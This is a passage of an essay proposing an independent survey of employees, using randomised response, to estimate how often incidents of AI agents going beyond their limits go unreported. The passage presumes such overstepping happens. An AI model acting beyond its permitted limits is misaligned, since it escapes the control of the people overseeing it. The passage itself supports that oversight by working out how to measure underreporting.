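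A useful survey would ask employees whether they had seen an AI agent go beyond its limits in the past year, whether they reported it, to whom, and if not, why not. Researchers could compare the answers with the company's count of incidents, as the health inspectors did with patients' records. An outside organisation would need to run the survey, because employees who are afraid of the company will not answer its questionnaire candidly.

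Even then, employees on small teams might worry that their answers would identify them. A method called randomised response addresses this. Suppose a survey asks employees whether they have kept quiet about a serious incident. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 62% say yes, about 50 points of that come from heads. The other 12 points come from the half who tossed tails, so about 24% of the staff have kept quiet about an incident. The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 200 respondents, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, which is wide but enough to distinguish a company where almost everyone reports from one where a quarter of the staff do not.
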